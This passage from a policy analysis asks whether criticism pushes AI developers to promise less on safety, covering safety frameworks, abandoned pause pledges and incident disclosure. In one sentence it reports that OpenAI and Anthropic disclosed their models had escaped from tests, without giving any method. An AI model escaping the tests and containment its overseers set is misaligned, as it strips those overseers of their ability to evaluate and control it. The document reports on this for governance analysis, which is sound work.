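### Whether criticism leads companies to promise less

Some evidence suggests that developers draw more criticism when they are specific and open. Mistral, a French developer that signed the Seoul commitments, had not published a safety framework when the institute assessed it, more than a year after the deadline. It received the lowest grade of the nine, but seems to have attracted much less public criticism for this than xAI did for its late update.

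Disclosing failures may carry a similar penalty. In July 2026, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Three months later, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. The agency may have chosen them because their models are among the most capable, but other developers could reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer.

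Criticism explains the retreat from pause pledges less well. If it were the main cause, we would expect companies to have abandoned the promises that critics had accused them of breaking. Instead, Google and xAI published their safety documents more promptly after complaints about delays, and OpenAI improved its treatment of departing staff. The pause pledges had not caused a comparable scandal, but keeping them could have hurt a developer far more than keeping the other promises, because it might have had to stop training or releasing its best models.

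Companies have also made some of their frameworks more detailed. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control to its own. The institute noted that developers published fuller documents as American and European legal deadlines approached. The companies now promise more testing and reporting, but they have also given themselves more freedom to continue when the results are bad.
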